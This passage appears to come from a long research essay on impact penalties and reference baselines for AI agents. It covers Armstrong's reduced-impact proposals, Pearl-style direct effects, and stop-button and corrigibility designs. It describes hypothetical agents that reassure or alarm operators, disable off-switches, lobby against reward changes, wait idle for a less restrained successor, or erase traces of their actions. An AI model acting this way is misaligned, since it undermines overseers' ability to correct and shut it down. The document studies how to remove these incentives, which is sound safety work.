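Without a reference world, the robot has an incentive to reassure the operators, which is an incentive to interfere under the definition. With a reference world, it gets no credit for making goods possible and loses some for making cleaning slower, so it does better by staying silent. If making goods were the only future task, both totals with a reference world would be 0, and the robot would be indifferent between reassuring the operators and staying silent.

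The definition still allows the robot to send the reassuring message if its task gives it a strong enough reason, such as being unable to finish a job in a closed factory. But the safety reward mustn't give it a reason to prevent a needless halt.

An AUP-style penalty is stricter because it counts gains as well as losses. It adds the two differences, 0.729 and 0.171, and penalizes the message by 0.9. If the reference world is one where the robot has done nothing since the start, the penalty continues for as long as production does. A robot that has reassured its operators so that it can finish a job therefore has a reason to alarm them afterward, just as the agent in Offset had a reason to put the vase back.

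The argument that an agent doesn't cause the bad outcomes of doing nothing is much less convincing here than in the sushi restaurant, because the operators halt production in response to the robot's silence. In the comments on her 2020 post, Krakovna compares doing nothing to never being deployed. An undeployed robot's silence wouldn't alarm anyone, so the comparison fails once people expect the robot to work.

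The proof by Krakovna and colleagues also covers only deterministic environments, but operators may react differently from one day to the next. Even a human who only sometimes breaks a vase causes difficulties.

Even in a predictable world, an agent can pass the test and still manipulate people after completing its task. The inaction agents in Offset would pass, because without a reward for rescuing the vase they would leave it on the belt. They put it back only after the reward has led them to take it off. Similarly, an AI with no task has no success to hide from its programmers, so a test that removes the task can't show whether the AI would alter them after succeeding.

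## Keeping the reaction out of the never-switched-on world

If the operators' reaction is left out of the comparison, the agent has less reason to manage it. Armstrong suggested several ways to keep it out of the never-switched-on baseline, some in blog posts and some in his paper with Levinstein. They are thought experiments, so the case for and against each rests on argument.

### A failure that surprises nobody

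Armstrong and Levinstein refer in their footnote to an arrangement meant to stop people from treating a failed start as a shock or simply trying again. The start signal first passes through an extra stage on the wire, which blocks it one time in a hundred. If it gets through, it goes on to the unstable gas, which blocks it with the tiny probability ε. The operators must have no way of telling which of the two stopped the signal, though the AI may know.

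The agent still compares the actual world with the one in which the gas blocked the signal. In that world, the operators see an agent that hasn't started and ask themselves why:

P(first stage | failure) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε.

If ε is one in a billion, the chance that the gas was responsible is about one in ten million. The operators will therefore blame the first stage and behave like people who have seen a one-in-a-hundred event, which is unlucky but no reason to doubt their understanding of the world.

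The first stage also makes the operators less likely to look for a fault. In the earlier example, they suspected a loose connector, but a loose connector has a one in ten thousand chance of occurring, which makes it a hundred times less likely than a block at the first stage.

A known chance of failure keeps the operators from being shocked when the agent doesn't switch on, but they still want the agent and could simply try again. If anything, people expect to have to restart a device that fails one time in a hundred. Armstrong's answer is that such a failure is common enough for the operators to plan for it. They can commit in advance to not simply switching the agent on again, or take out insurance to the same end. The insurer could, for example, pay for the lost work for as long as the agent stays off.

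The promise doesn't have to be perfect, because even a rough one makes the penalty much more predictable. If there is a 10% chance that the operators break it and restart the agent, the restart probability ρ is 0.1, and a quiet-world impact of 0.8 shrinks only to 0.72. At 20% it shrinks to 0.64. Without a promise, ρ is close to 1, where a small error in its estimate changes the penalty greatly.

The secrecy is easier to break. If a technician reads a log and finds that the signal passed the first stage, the operators learn that a one-in-a-billion event has happened and are shocked after all. But an impact penalty may not need the secrecy. The agent could compare the actual world with one in which the first stage blocked the signal, since a conditional probability is just as well defined for a one-in-a-hundred event. The designers could then leave out the gas. Armstrong kept it because many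 of his other designs rely on events that almost never happen.

The arrangement is no use if a failed start would be a disaster, because the operators would have to accept that disaster one time in a hundred.

### A promise not to ask again

Armstrong later needed the same kind of promise for an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which he and O'Rourke described in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Occasionally an automatic system hides the Oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the Oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. It therefore has nothing to gain by manipulating its readers, and it does best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

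In their experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would make 6 if nobody saw the forecast makes 7.8 if a forecast of 6 is public (70% of the 6 it would have made, plus 60% of the forecast). The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones.

After hiding an answer, the operators mustn't put the same question to a second Oracle, because the first would then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. In the example, the second Oracle answers 6, the profit after people read that is 7.8, so the first Oracle answers 7.8. With a third Oracle behind the second, the first would answer 8.88. The longer the chain, the closer the first Oracle's answer comes to 10.5, the only forecast that would come true if people read it. The design was supposed to prevent such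 self-fulfilling forecasts.

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that operators would hold back. They expect people to want answers to all their questions and to ask again, perhaps in different words. The same doubt is reasonable for the two-stage switch, especially over many uses. In 300 starts, the first stage will block about three, and each time the operators will want the agent and have a button that would probably start it.

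These failures at least provide evidence, because a one-in-a-hundred event happens often enough for people to observe how operators respond, while a one-in-a-billion event does not. If the operators restart the agent after one failure in three, later agents may estimate ρ at about a third, which leaves two thirds of the penalty in place.

### Clippy and Stapley

For retries, the footnote cites another post, *Acausal trade barriers*, which was written for a different problem. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can't communicate or affect each other. Each does its part because it expects the other to reason the same way.

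In the post's example, Clippy values only paperclips and Stapley values only staples. Each can cooperate by making ten of the items the other values, or defect by making one of its own. They are identical apart from their locations and goals, so each concludes that the other will choose as it does. They therefore cooperate, because each gets ten of the items it values if both cooperate and only one if both defect.

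To prevent this, Armstrong lets Clippy's start depend on a signal that almost certainly gets through, the event X, and replaces its utility p with

p′ = p − E(p|¬X).

Clippy now gets credit only for paperclips beyond the number it expects would exist if it had never been switched on. Stapley's utility changes in the same way.

| | Paperclips if Clippy runs | Paperclips if Clippy never starts | p′ |
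|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is running, so if it cooperates at all, it makes ten paperclips in either case. Clippy gets no credit for them and does better by defecting. A reader objected that anyone who writes the utilities can obviously make the agents defect, but the formula removes whatever Clippy would have received anyway, without reference to any particular deal.

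Armstrong and Levinstein say only that adapting this method could stop an AI from considering later attempts to switch it on. They don't explain what the AI should subtract, how the subtraction fits with the impact penalty, or why a method for agents that can't observe each other should work for operators who can see that the machine isn't running. The following reconstruction is one possible way to supply these missing explanations.

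Suppose the agent subtracts from its task reward u whatever it would expect if it had never started:

U′ = u − E(u|¬X) − μR.

If the operators would start a copy with probability ρ, and the copy would choose the same plan, then E(u|¬X) is ρu. The penalty has already shrunk to (1 − ρ) times its size in the quiet reference world, so

U′ = (1 − ρ) · (u − μR_quiet).

The reward and the penalty shrink by the same factor, so the plans rank as they would if nobody reacted. In the paperclip example, a restart with ρ = 0.99 led the agent to take over the steel industry. With the subtraction, the modest plan scores 0.007 and the takeover −0.08. The agent chooses the modest plan, and the designers don't need to know ρ.

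This result holds only if the copy's choice changes with the agent's. If the operators would switch to a different supplier's AI, E(u|¬X) is the same whatever the agent does. Subtracting it from every plan's score doesn't change how the plans rank, and the penalty is still too small for any plan that resembles the replacement's.

The same weakness appears when designers tune μ. In the discussion below *Reduced impact AI*, a reader pointed out that tuning gives the AI a reason to stay idle and wait for a less restrained successor. Armstrong replied that trade barriers or some variant could prevent this, but he didn't work out how. Suppose the AI could earn 0.9 now, its successor would earn 1, and both count towards the AI's task. If the designers would also weaken the penalty after a failed start, the AI subtracts 1 whether it works or stays idle. Leaving aside its own penalty, working scores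 −0.1 and staying idle scores 0, so the AI still prefers to wait.

The barrier also fails against anyone who can see whether the agent has started. Such a person can promise Clippy ten paperclips if it runs and does them a favour. Those paperclips wouldn't exist without Clippy, so they count in full. Armstrong later discussed an extreme case, an agent that might be in a simulation. The switch would be part of the simulation, and the people running it could watch the signal arrive and respond. An agent that takes this possibility seriously will act partly on those people's preferences.

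His remedy is to let the agent care only, or mainly, about worlds that follow the known laws of physics and last for trillions of years. An agent that really is in a simulation is then worse off for ignoring that possibility. The remedy also doesn't address ordinary operators, who live in a realistic world and can look at the machine.

### A box that hides whether the AI is running

People can't react to an idle AI if they don't know it is idle. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest putting the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is on. The impact penalty, not the box, is supposed to restrain the AI.

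*Reduced impact AI* describes a similar arrangement, in which the AI has a private room. After an hour, the operators overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously. The AI compares how probable the state of the world fifty years later would be with and without it, and tries to leave no evidence either way. One reader worried that it could do whatever it wanted for 49 years and spend the last year erasing the evidence. Armstrong answered that it would also have to recreate the art and societies that would have existed, and replace the light that had already left the solar system. That makes a complete cover-up very hard, but it is no reason to expect that the AI won't erase smaller traces.

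The box works best if nobody would notice what the AI does. In one example, the AI adds a few paperclips to a stream running through the room, and nobody counts them carefully. But a company has little reason to buy a paperclip machine if it can't tell whether the machine is running. If people are waiting for an answer, they can tell from the silence that the AI is off. Rubi and Johannes describe the result as a vacuum, in which people who miss their oracle look for another system that can make the prediction.

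Something else therefore has to produce a message when the AI is off. *Reduced impact AI* gives an example in which a comet is heading for Earth and the AI has to supply the coordinates for a laser. If the AI is off, random fluctuations in a gas produce a message instead. The reference world is the one in which this message happens to be exactly the coordinates the AI would have sent. The operators there receive them on time, destroy the comet, and have no reason to restart anything. The message is the same in both worlds, so neither the message nor people's response to it counts as impact. If people would run a second AI because the first did so well, they do so in both worlds, provided they know of the success only through the message.

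This answers the question about useful work, but the penalty no longer covers the message, which could itself be dangerous. The coincidence is also extremely unlikely, since 100 random bytes match a given message about once in 10²⁴¹ tries. Anyone who found a sensible message would conclude that the AI had started in some other way, perhaps because of a cosmic ray, so the definition has to specify that the gas produced the message. Another reader objected that the AI might still find it more plausible that aliens were controlling the gas, and would then measure its impact against a world with such aliens. Very short messages reduce this problem.

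A stand-in that answers from inside the box when the main AI is off can make the coincidence less extreme. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a human, a simpler AI or a chatbot. But then the AI can minimize its impact by imitating the chatbot perfectly. To get better answers, the operators announce after a year whether the advice was good, and the AI compares only worlds in which they announce that it was. Armstrong (2015), in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, uses stock picking as an example. If the AI is off, an algorithm picks one of a thousand stocks at random, so the reference world is one in which it happened to pick the best, which has a one in a thousand chance.

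This works less well each time the same AI is used. If the AI picks the best stock three times, the reference world must contain three lucky picks, and the odds of that are one in a billion. At those odds, the most likely explanation for the good advice may be that an AI was running after all, so the reference world again contains one. The operators can keep the odds at one in a thousand by using a new AI with its own switch for every question and treating the earlier successes as background.

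In a comment on that post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed doing without a stand-in during most runs. With 1% probability the operators don't run the AI, and with another 1% they run it and shred its output. The penalty depends on how well a hypothetical observer could tell these two cases apart. In another 2% of cases the operators compare the AI's output with a human's, and in the remaining 96% they use the AI's output as intended. Christiano wasn't optimistic that such a scheme would prevent side effects.

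His version puts the same silence into both compared worlds, so the operators' disappointment cancels out, but a restart doesn't. If they respond to a missing answer by running a copy, and the copy would take over an industry just as the original would, the observer sees a takeover in both cases. The operators would still have to accept that some answers never arrive.

### Assuming that the other AI stays off

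Operators can also leave their own behaviour alone and change what the agent cares about. In the asteroid example, Alice and Bob each supply one coordinate for a laser, and each acts as if the other were off. This doesn't require Alice to believe anything false. *Utility vs Probability* warns that false beliefs may be unstable and shows how to get the same behaviour by changing the utility. When Alice compares two actions, the expected gain from choosing one over the other is

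P(Bob on) · gain if on + P(Bob off) · gain if off.

If every outcome with Bob on has the same value to her, the first term is zero, so only the second can affect her choice, however unlikely it is that Bob is off. If that chance is one in a million, the correct coordinate is worth only a millionth more to her than a wrong one, but that is enough for her to choose it.

For a restart, the agent would measure its impact against a world in which its own start and every later start failed. That world is close to the quiet reference world, so the measured impact returns to about 0.8. But the later starts have to fail by chance. If the operators decide not to try again, the agent will infer a reason, and the most likely one may be that the company has gone bankrupt. Its reference world then includes a bankruptcy. The operators would therefore need a separate random switch for every later start.

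Even with such switches, repeated failures are suspicious. A stage that blocks one signal in a hundred will block two in a row one time in ten thousand, and the designers estimate the chance of a loose connector to be the same. After two failures, a loose connector is as likely as bad luck, so the designers have reason to take the machine apart.

The agent must also be unable to influence whether the other AI starts. Otherwise, the value it gives to worlds with that AI on may give it a reason to interfere. If those worlds are all worth 0 and the others up to 1, Alice has a reason to sabotage Bob. Similarly, an agent that cares only about worlds without a restart has a reason to prevent a restart. Designers can adjust the values so that both kinds of world are equally good in expectation, but the adjustment depends on the agent's own probabilities. Something the agent learns or does before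 the switch operates can make them unequal again.

The assumption works best for two AIs that stay in separate boxes. Armstrong and Levinstein expect trouble if they are robots that can meet, because each would have to explain away the other's presence and might do almost anything. In a related design by Armstrong, the AI cares only about worlds in which random noise has overwritten another AI's start code of 100 binary digits. Once it sees the correct code arrive, it cares only about worlds in which the noise happened to produce that code, a chance of one in 2¹⁰⁰. The other AI is on in those worlds, so the first AI begins to take it into account. The first AI still behaves sensibly, but the assumption no longer restricts it.

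Armstrong's own objection is more serious. Alice could build a robot to send the coordinate for her, one that sends the correct coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if he is on. If Bob is off, the robot is useful and has a low impact, so it meets all her requirements. What it does if Bob is on makes no difference to her, even though he almost certainly is on.

The purchasing agent need not intend any harm. Suppose it assumes that nobody will ever start another agent, and writes an ordering script that never checks for orders from elsewhere. The script works perfectly if that assumption holds, but if the operators start a second agent, the company may pay for everything twice.

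Armstrong and Levinstein give an extreme version, a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. The rule has no impact under the assumption. It looks artificial, but they know of no easy way to tell artificial rules from natural ones. They compare this difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the made-up colour "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date fits "grue" as well as "green".

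Armstrong proposed a patch in which Alice loses utility if a hypothetical superintelligence, examining everything she produces, could work out that it mattered whether Bob was on or off. If the robot's program doesn't depend on Bob, even indirectly, the robot should behave the same way whether he is on or off. The idea comes from *Restrictions that are hard to hack*, which compares two children whose parent will check on them at midnight. One plays quietly all evening. The other makes noise but falls silent for two minutes from 23:59, so only that child's behaviour reveals when the parent checks.

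According to an edit to that post, the method doesn't seem to work as stated. For example, a rule that all paperclips must contain gold could lead an AI to make paperclips of a certain commercial value or to leave traces of gold in unpurified iron. These results are very different, and neither reveals the rule. In the comments, the approach is described as "very wobbly". Without a working fix, the objection still applies to any agent that can build things or write programs, though much less to one that can only send a number.

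### What each remedy demands

| Remedy | What operators must commit to | What the agent must assume | Long use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage switch | Leaving the agent off after a failure and not finding out which stage failed | That the operators will probably keep their promise | Every failure tests the promise, but a few breaches do limited damage |
| Trade barrier, as reconstructed here | Replacing the agent only with a copy | That the copy would choose as it does | Fails once the operators change to a different model |
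| Concealing box | Not looking inside | That noise or a stand-in produced an equally good answer | Needs a new AI and a new switch for each question |
| Other AI stays off | A random switch on every later start | Nothing false, but it ignores worlds in which the other AI is on | Fails when the agent meets the other AI or builds something that will |

The two-stage switch has the fewest hidden conditions, and the operators can check from experience whether they are doing what it requires of them. But it fits current practice poorly, because a company would have to turn off automatic restarts and fallback models and accept losing one start in a hundred. The concealing box suits an AI that answers occasional short questions, and the fourth remedy is also safest for that kind of AI. A purchasing agent that works every day and deals with hundreds of people can't hide whether it is running, and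 it will soon encounter whatever the operators put in its place.

All four remedies also depend on a start signal that can fail. For an agent that has been running since Monday and is deciding on Thursday whether to cancel 40 contracts, the stepwise inaction baseline is what would happen if it stopped now. Gas or a faulty switch couldn't explain its silence in that case, and its operators have already seen it work.

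## Holding the operators' behaviour fixed in a causal model

An agent that is already running can model a case in which it stops working and its operators carry on as if it hadn't. This doesn't require a start signal to fail, because the designers make the change inside the agent's model of the world. The model needs the agent's action A, the operators' behaviour H, and the outcome W. A affects W directly, for example when the agent sends a cancellation letter, and also through H, because the operators may react if the agent is idle.

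Write H(a) for what the operators do if the agent takes action a, and W(a, H(a)) for the outcome. The ordinary comparison with inaction is then the total effect of the action:

W(a, H(a)) − W(∅, H(∅)).

To leave out the reaction to idleness, designers can copy the operators' behaviour from the world where the agent acts into the world where it is idle:

W(a, H(a)) − W(∅, H(a)).

This is a direct effect, because the operators do the same things in both worlds.

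For the purchasing agent, a is the plan to cancel 40 contracts. If the operators would restart an idle agent, the idle world ends the week with 38 cancellations, and the total effect is 40 − 38 = 2. With the copied behaviour, nobody restarts the agent, so the idle world has no cancellations and the direct effect is 40. The direct effect is still 40 if the operators would take over by hand or halt all purchasing, because the calculation no longer includes their response to an idle agent.

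### Which behaviour to copy

The concept of a direct effect comes from statistics. A birth-control pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancies, which can cause clots too. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses this example to explain why a researcher may want to separate the two paths. The purchasing agent's total effect of 2 cancelled contracts also combines two large effects that nearly offset each other. The agent cancels 40 contracts itself, but by working it prevents a restart that would have cancelled 38.

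Pearl's own definition copies the behaviour in the other direction. His natural direct effect is

W(a, H(∅)) − W(∅, H(∅)),

so the operators react to idleness in both worlds. They would start a second agent even though the first was working. If the second agent chose the same contracts, they would already be gone, and the effect would again be 40 − 38 = 2.

The version that gives 40 is Pearl's natural direct effect for the opposite change, from working to idle, with the sign reversed. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) calls it the total direct effect. Both directions give the same answer in a linear model, but restarts aren't linear, because a second agent makes a difference only if the first one hasn't done the work.

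Designers could also choose the operators' behaviour themselves, such as an ordinary working week, and use it in both worlds. Pearl calls the resulting difference in outcomes a controlled direct effect. Designers then don't have to predict what the operators would have done.

### Measuring a world that never occurs

Designers can't easily observe a world where the agent is idle but the operators act as they would if it were working. They can stop the agent and tell the operators to follow a schedule, but they can't see what the same operators would have done that week if the agent had worked. Pearl describes the same problem with a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. To find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated, a doctor has to treat the patient, who is then no longer untreated.

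*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) adds that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how somebody could bring it about. The purchasing agent's designers could do this by secretly pausing the agent for a few days while its status page still showed it working. Pearl mentions a similar case, in which a company wants to know what a decision would achieve if hidden from a competitor.

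If nothing unknown influences both the operators and the outcome, the designers can calculate the average direct effect from ordinary data:

Σ [E(W | a, h) − E(W | ∅, h)] · P(h | a).

The sum runs over every way h the operators might behave. Suppose that while the agent works, they leave purchasing alone in 90% of weeks. In the other 10%, they review the contracts themselves and cancel four that the agent would have cancelled anyway. The agent's own contribution is 40 in weeks when they leave purchasing alone and 36 in weeks when they review contracts, so the direct effect is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 36 = 39.6. The designers still need data on weeks in which the agent was idle and the operators behaved normally, and such weeks are rare if the operators always react to the agent being idle.

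The calculation also breaks down over longer periods. The contracts the agent cancels on Monday affect what the operators do on Tuesday, and both affect which contracts remain on Friday. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, explain that experiments can't generally separate these paths of influence when there is more than one time step. A simulator can, but the result depends on how accurately it models the operators.

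### Four ways to imagine an idle agent

Even "suppose the agent were idle" has several meanings. Armstrong distinguishes four, using the example of a juror in a murder trial. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that the defendant took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to disregard it. The juror believes the journalist but has to reason as if the defendant had not been at the brawl.

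On the causal reading, the juror sets the brawl to "no", cuts its links to its causes and works out the consequences. But the journalist and the judge still said what they said, and the juror may need a conspiracy against the defendant to explain their statements. A conspiracy suggests that the defendant is innocent, which is not what the judge meant.

On the evidential reading, the juror treats "no" as a discovery and also revises beliefs about what led to it. If the defendant has the tattoo of a gang whose members all took part, the juror might suppose that somebody is tattooing people in their sleep. The closest-world reading avoids such explanations by changing as little as possible, but it can change things the juror has seen or heard, so that the journalist never spoke.

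The closest-model reading is for cases where someone knows too much about a fact to easily imagine it being different. A palaeontologist can hardly suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago instead of 66 million, because so much else would have to be different. The palaeontologist therefore uses a layperson's model of the world, in which the date is easy to change.

The four readings lead to different behaviour by the purchasing agent's operators.

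| Reading | Why the agent is idle | What the operators do | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | No reason | Restart it | 38 |
| Evidential | A likely cause, such as a server failure | Repair the servers, then restart it | Depends on the cause |
| Closest world | Whatever takes the fewest changes | Nothing, if a missed alert is a smaller change than a restart | 0 or 38 |
| Closest model | An outsider sees nothing odd in a quiet week | Nothing | 0 |

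The total effect applies the causal reading only to the agent. The direct effect also applies it to the operators, so they stay calm without any cause. On the evidential reading, their calm would need an explanation, and the most likely one may be that the company has closed. The other two readings can produce a reference world where the operators don't react, without a separate rule for them, but the designers would have to define how close one world is to another, or decide whose simpler model the agent should use. Armstrong leaves the measure of closeness open and thinks the choice of model depends on the purpose of the exercise.

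### What goes wrong when nobody reacts

If people never react to the agent being idle, the idle world soon becomes unrealistic. Suppose the company has three weeks of screws in stock. The idle world looks normal until the fourth week, when production stops, unfilled orders pile up, and the employees still come to work but do nothing about it. Compared with that world, an agent that placed a routine order for screws appears to have saved the factory, so the order counts as an enormous impact. The copied behaviour may also make no sense, for example if the employees spend the week unpacking deliveries that nobody ordered. Comparing the worlds over a shorter period avoids most of these problems but misses slow damage.

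The method fails in a different way if the agent acts through its operators. Suppose it persuades a manager to cancel the 40 contracts. The manager's behaviour is part of H(a), so the manager also cancels them in the idle world, even though the agent did no persuading there, and the direct effect is 40 − 40 = 0.

Copying can also remove the penalty for avoiding shutdown, which in the Correction experiment depended on the idle agent being off. Suppose the operators would shut down the purchasing agent for being idle. If it disables the switch and keeps working, they have no reason to use the switch, so under copying they don't use it in the idle world either. An auxiliary goal worth 250 to a running agent is then worth 250 in both worlds, and the penalty for disabling the switch falls from 250 to 0.

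Copying does less harm if the operators want to stop the agent because of something it is doing. They press a switch that no longer works, and copying makes them press it in the idle world too, where it does work. The agent is then off in the idle world, so the penalty is 250 again. Designers can also keep a timed shutdown, like the one in Correction, in the reference world by treating the timer as part of the machinery instead of part of H.

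### Fixing the routine in one world only

A partial reply is to hold people to their routine in the idle world and leave them free in the world where the agent acts. If h₀ is the routine, the comparison becomes

W(a, H(a)) − W(∅, h₀).

In the first two rows of the table, the operators would restart an idle agent, and impact is the number of cancellations. In the last row, they would shut it down, and impact is the change in the auxiliary goal.

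| What the agent does | People react in both worlds | Behaviour copied into the idle world | Routine in the idle world only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels 40 contracts itself | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Persuades a manager to cancel 40 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Disables its off-switch to keep working | 250 | 0 | 0 |

Holding the operators' behaviour fixed deals with persuasion, because the manager follows the routine in the idle world and cancels nothing. It doesn't address the missing screws or the off-switch. Designers could write a shutdown into the routine, but then an agent that straightens a shelf might again count as having avoided a shutdown.

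The reply also counts everything people do in response to the agent's work, so the agent again has a reason to lock the ordering system before employees can place replacement orders.

It is also unclear what the routine is. If it is what employees did before the company had an agent, they do the purchasing by hand and cancel the ten worst contracts, and the plan has an impact of 30. If it is what they do now, it may consist largely of approving the agent's orders, and in the idle world there are none to approve.

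### When people react at random

Operators don't react in the same way every time. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this difficulty in an appendix to their work on future tasks. Their example is an agent whose baseline is to stay still in a room. A person walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90%.

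A comparison of averages can't enforce this. In the idle world, the vase survives 90% of the time. An agent that always protects the vase from the person, and then smashes it at random one time in ten, produces the same average. If the agent compares the vase's actual state with the average state, doing nothing counts as an impact of 0.1 when the vase survives and 0.9 when the person breaks it.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each run with one specific alternative. A simulator generates its chance events from a number called a random seed, so the same seed reproduces the same events. With the seed fixed, the vase breaks in the idle world exactly when this person, on this occasion, would have broken it. Doing nothing then has an impact of 0 in every run. Saving the vase from a clumsy person has an impact of 1, and so does smashing a vase that would have survived. They refine their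 definition of interference by applying the test separately to each seed, but they don't know how to implement this outside a simulator.

For example, the purchasing agent's total effect this week may be 2 or 40, depending on whether a particular employee would have opened the right screen on Tuesday and noticed that the agent had done nothing. While the agent is working, nobody finds out whether that employee would have noticed.

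Collecting more data doesn't solve this. *WhatIf* (2026), a method for robots that handle objects, shows that two causal models can predict the same outcomes for every action and the same average effects, yet differ on individual cases. Suppose people break the vase 10% of the time when a robot stands idle and 8% of the time when it works. Perhaps the 8% would have broken it anyway, and the working robot stops the remaining 2% from doing so. Or perhaps it makes all of the 10% more careful and startles a different 8% into breaking the vase. An experiment would yield the same two percentages either way, but the robot changes the result for 2% of people in the first case and 18% in the second.

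*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate for such situations. It is the probability that somebody does worse under an action that is better on average, or

Pr(Y(a) − Y(a′) < 0 | X = x),

where Y(a) and Y(a′) are the person's outcomes under the two actions and x is the present state. In the example, the harm rate is 0 if the robot only prevents accidents and 8% if it startles new people.

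The closest substitute for a seed is to infer hidden conditions from what actually happened. In *WhatIf*, the robot's model uses the result of one push to estimate an object's mass and friction and any disturbances, then predicts what a different push would have done under the same conditions. This is reasonable for a block, which weighs the same however the robot pushes it, but it works less well for operators, because how they treat a working agent reveals little about how they would have treated an idle one.

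### Designs that change the modelled people

Some researchers have altered the people in an agent's model for a different purpose, to stop the agent from manipulating real people. They usually change how the agent calculates its reward, not an impact penalty. If the reward ignores what the agent achieves through a manager, the agent gains nothing by persuading the manager, but if only the penalty ignores it, the agent can still gain by persuading the manager and isn't penalised for the results.

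Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, like a person's political beliefs. Their agent calculates its reward as if the delicate part were in the state it would have reached after some default action. In a small test, a person blocks the short way to an ice cream. An agent gets a reward of 1 for going the long way round and 10 for taking the short way, and it can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in to get the larger reward. Their agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

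When an agent's idleness alarms people, the result depends on the default action. If the default is the no-op, the modelled operators react to an idle agent, and the calculation copies their behaviour in the direction that gave an effect of 2. Farquhar and colleagues also allow a default policy that the designers trust, a rule for how people normally change, or people as they were at the start. Any of these could represent operators who see nothing wrong.

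A second experiment simulated an article recommender whose users come to like whatever it shows them. The new objective slowed the change in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An agent with no incentive to influence people may still influence them by accident, so designers may also want an impact penalty.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) has the agent choose its actions in a deliberately altered "planning world" and then carry them out in the real one. Pressing the stop button in the planning world has no effect on the agent, so it has no direct reason to keep people away from the button. But the people in the planning world still react to the button. If the agent considers threatening them until they help it make paperclips, it may predict that the threat will work better if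 it blocks the button first.

An earlier simulation, in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), shows how such reactions can distort a comparison. An agent runs a car factory and earns more for petrol cars than for electric ones, until people change its reward to penalize petrol cars. The agent can spend some of its resources on lobbying to delay the change. Designers can remove this incentive by compensating the agent, but the amount has to be exactly right. The agent stopped lobbying when it earned 2 for each electric car after the change. At 1.5 it still lobbied for a delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied to have the change sooner.

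The agent in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) therefore calculates the compensation itself, from an imagined future in which it ignores the change and goes on making petrol cars. When the imagined people put up with this, the real agent never lobbies. In a second version, they conclude that something is broken and, after about three steps, attack the factory and disable the equipment for petrol cars. The attack makes the imagined future less profitable, so the compensation no longer covers what the agent loses. The real agent then lobbies for a delay, although nobody in the real world has any reason to attack an agent that obeys. This lobbying occurs only when one lobbying action can delay the change by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step. Below that range lobbying isn't worthwhile, while an agent with more power can delay the imagined attack instead.

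This is the most direct evidence that people's reactions in an imagined world can change what an agent does in the real one. The people here object to disobedience rather than idleness, and the comparison sets compensation rather than a penalty, but the mechanism is the same. Holding the imagined people to their routine would restore the version without lobbying.

More recent work mostly limits what an agent has a reason to influence. It uses a test from causal diagrams, which says that an agent can have a reason to control something only if its decision affects that thing and that thing affects its reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an agent's reason to interfere with a human override in these terms. *MONA* (2025) proves that an agent trained on one step at a time, with a human's approval standing in for later consequences, has no reason to control later states, whereas an ordinary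 agent does. If an impact penalty were computed with a long rollout, the agent would regain that reason, because the operators' later reaction would then affect the penalty for the present step. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts any goal into one that accepts updates, without changing how the people are modelled.

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, the agent decides as if its choice could not influence any other agent. The modelled operators respond only to what the agent previously expected itself to do. If it expected to work, they treat it as working even when it considers doing nothing, much as they do in the direct effect. But the agent also decides as if it could not influence its own later decisions, and readers have objected that it could hardly plan more than one step ahead.

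The blog post *Stop button* proposes two models of people for the same agent. In one, a human tries to press the stop button whatever the agent does. In the other, nobody tries. The agent maximizes, in effect,

U = B_s + V_f,

where B_s measures whether the agent shuts down if somebody tries to press the button, and V_f measures how well it does its task if nobody tries. It gains nothing by frightening or reassuring people, because neither changes what they want in the model. It also has a reason to keep the button working, since a broken button lowers B_s.

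The post lists several drawbacks. The agent no longer tries to avoid behaviour that would make people want to stop it, so it has no reason to please them unless its task includes doing so. It might monitor people obsessively for signs that they want to press the button. It might also set up other systems that keep running after it shuts down.

In the discussion below the post *stop button towards a causal solution*, a reader objected that the agent trains only with people whose wishes are fixed. Real people's wishes depend on what the agent does, so a capable agent may notice the difference and behave in ways the training never tested. The post's author answered that training gives the agent no incentive to look for this difference, but later accepted that relying on worlds with fixed wishes was a big problem and proposed a revised version. The objection applies less to an impact penalty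 that fixes the operators' routine only in the world where the agent does nothing, because the agent still uses its ordinary model of people to predict the effects of its actions.

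## Replacing inaction with a different reference

If the agent is idle and people are assumed to keep to their routine, the imagined world soon becomes unrealistic, as in the factory whose employees do nothing about the missing screws. Designers can instead let people react normally and have the agent in the reference world do something that gives them less to react to. The agent might pause only briefly, follow a safe routine, hand its work to a person, or do whatever people expected of it.

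### Pausing for one step

The stepwise inaction baseline makes the smallest change. Its reference is a pause too short for the operators to notice, unless the agent also uses long rollouts. The agent only has to predict what follows from a no-op in its present state. It doesn't need to know how long it has been running, which Vika counts as an advantage over the inaction baseline.

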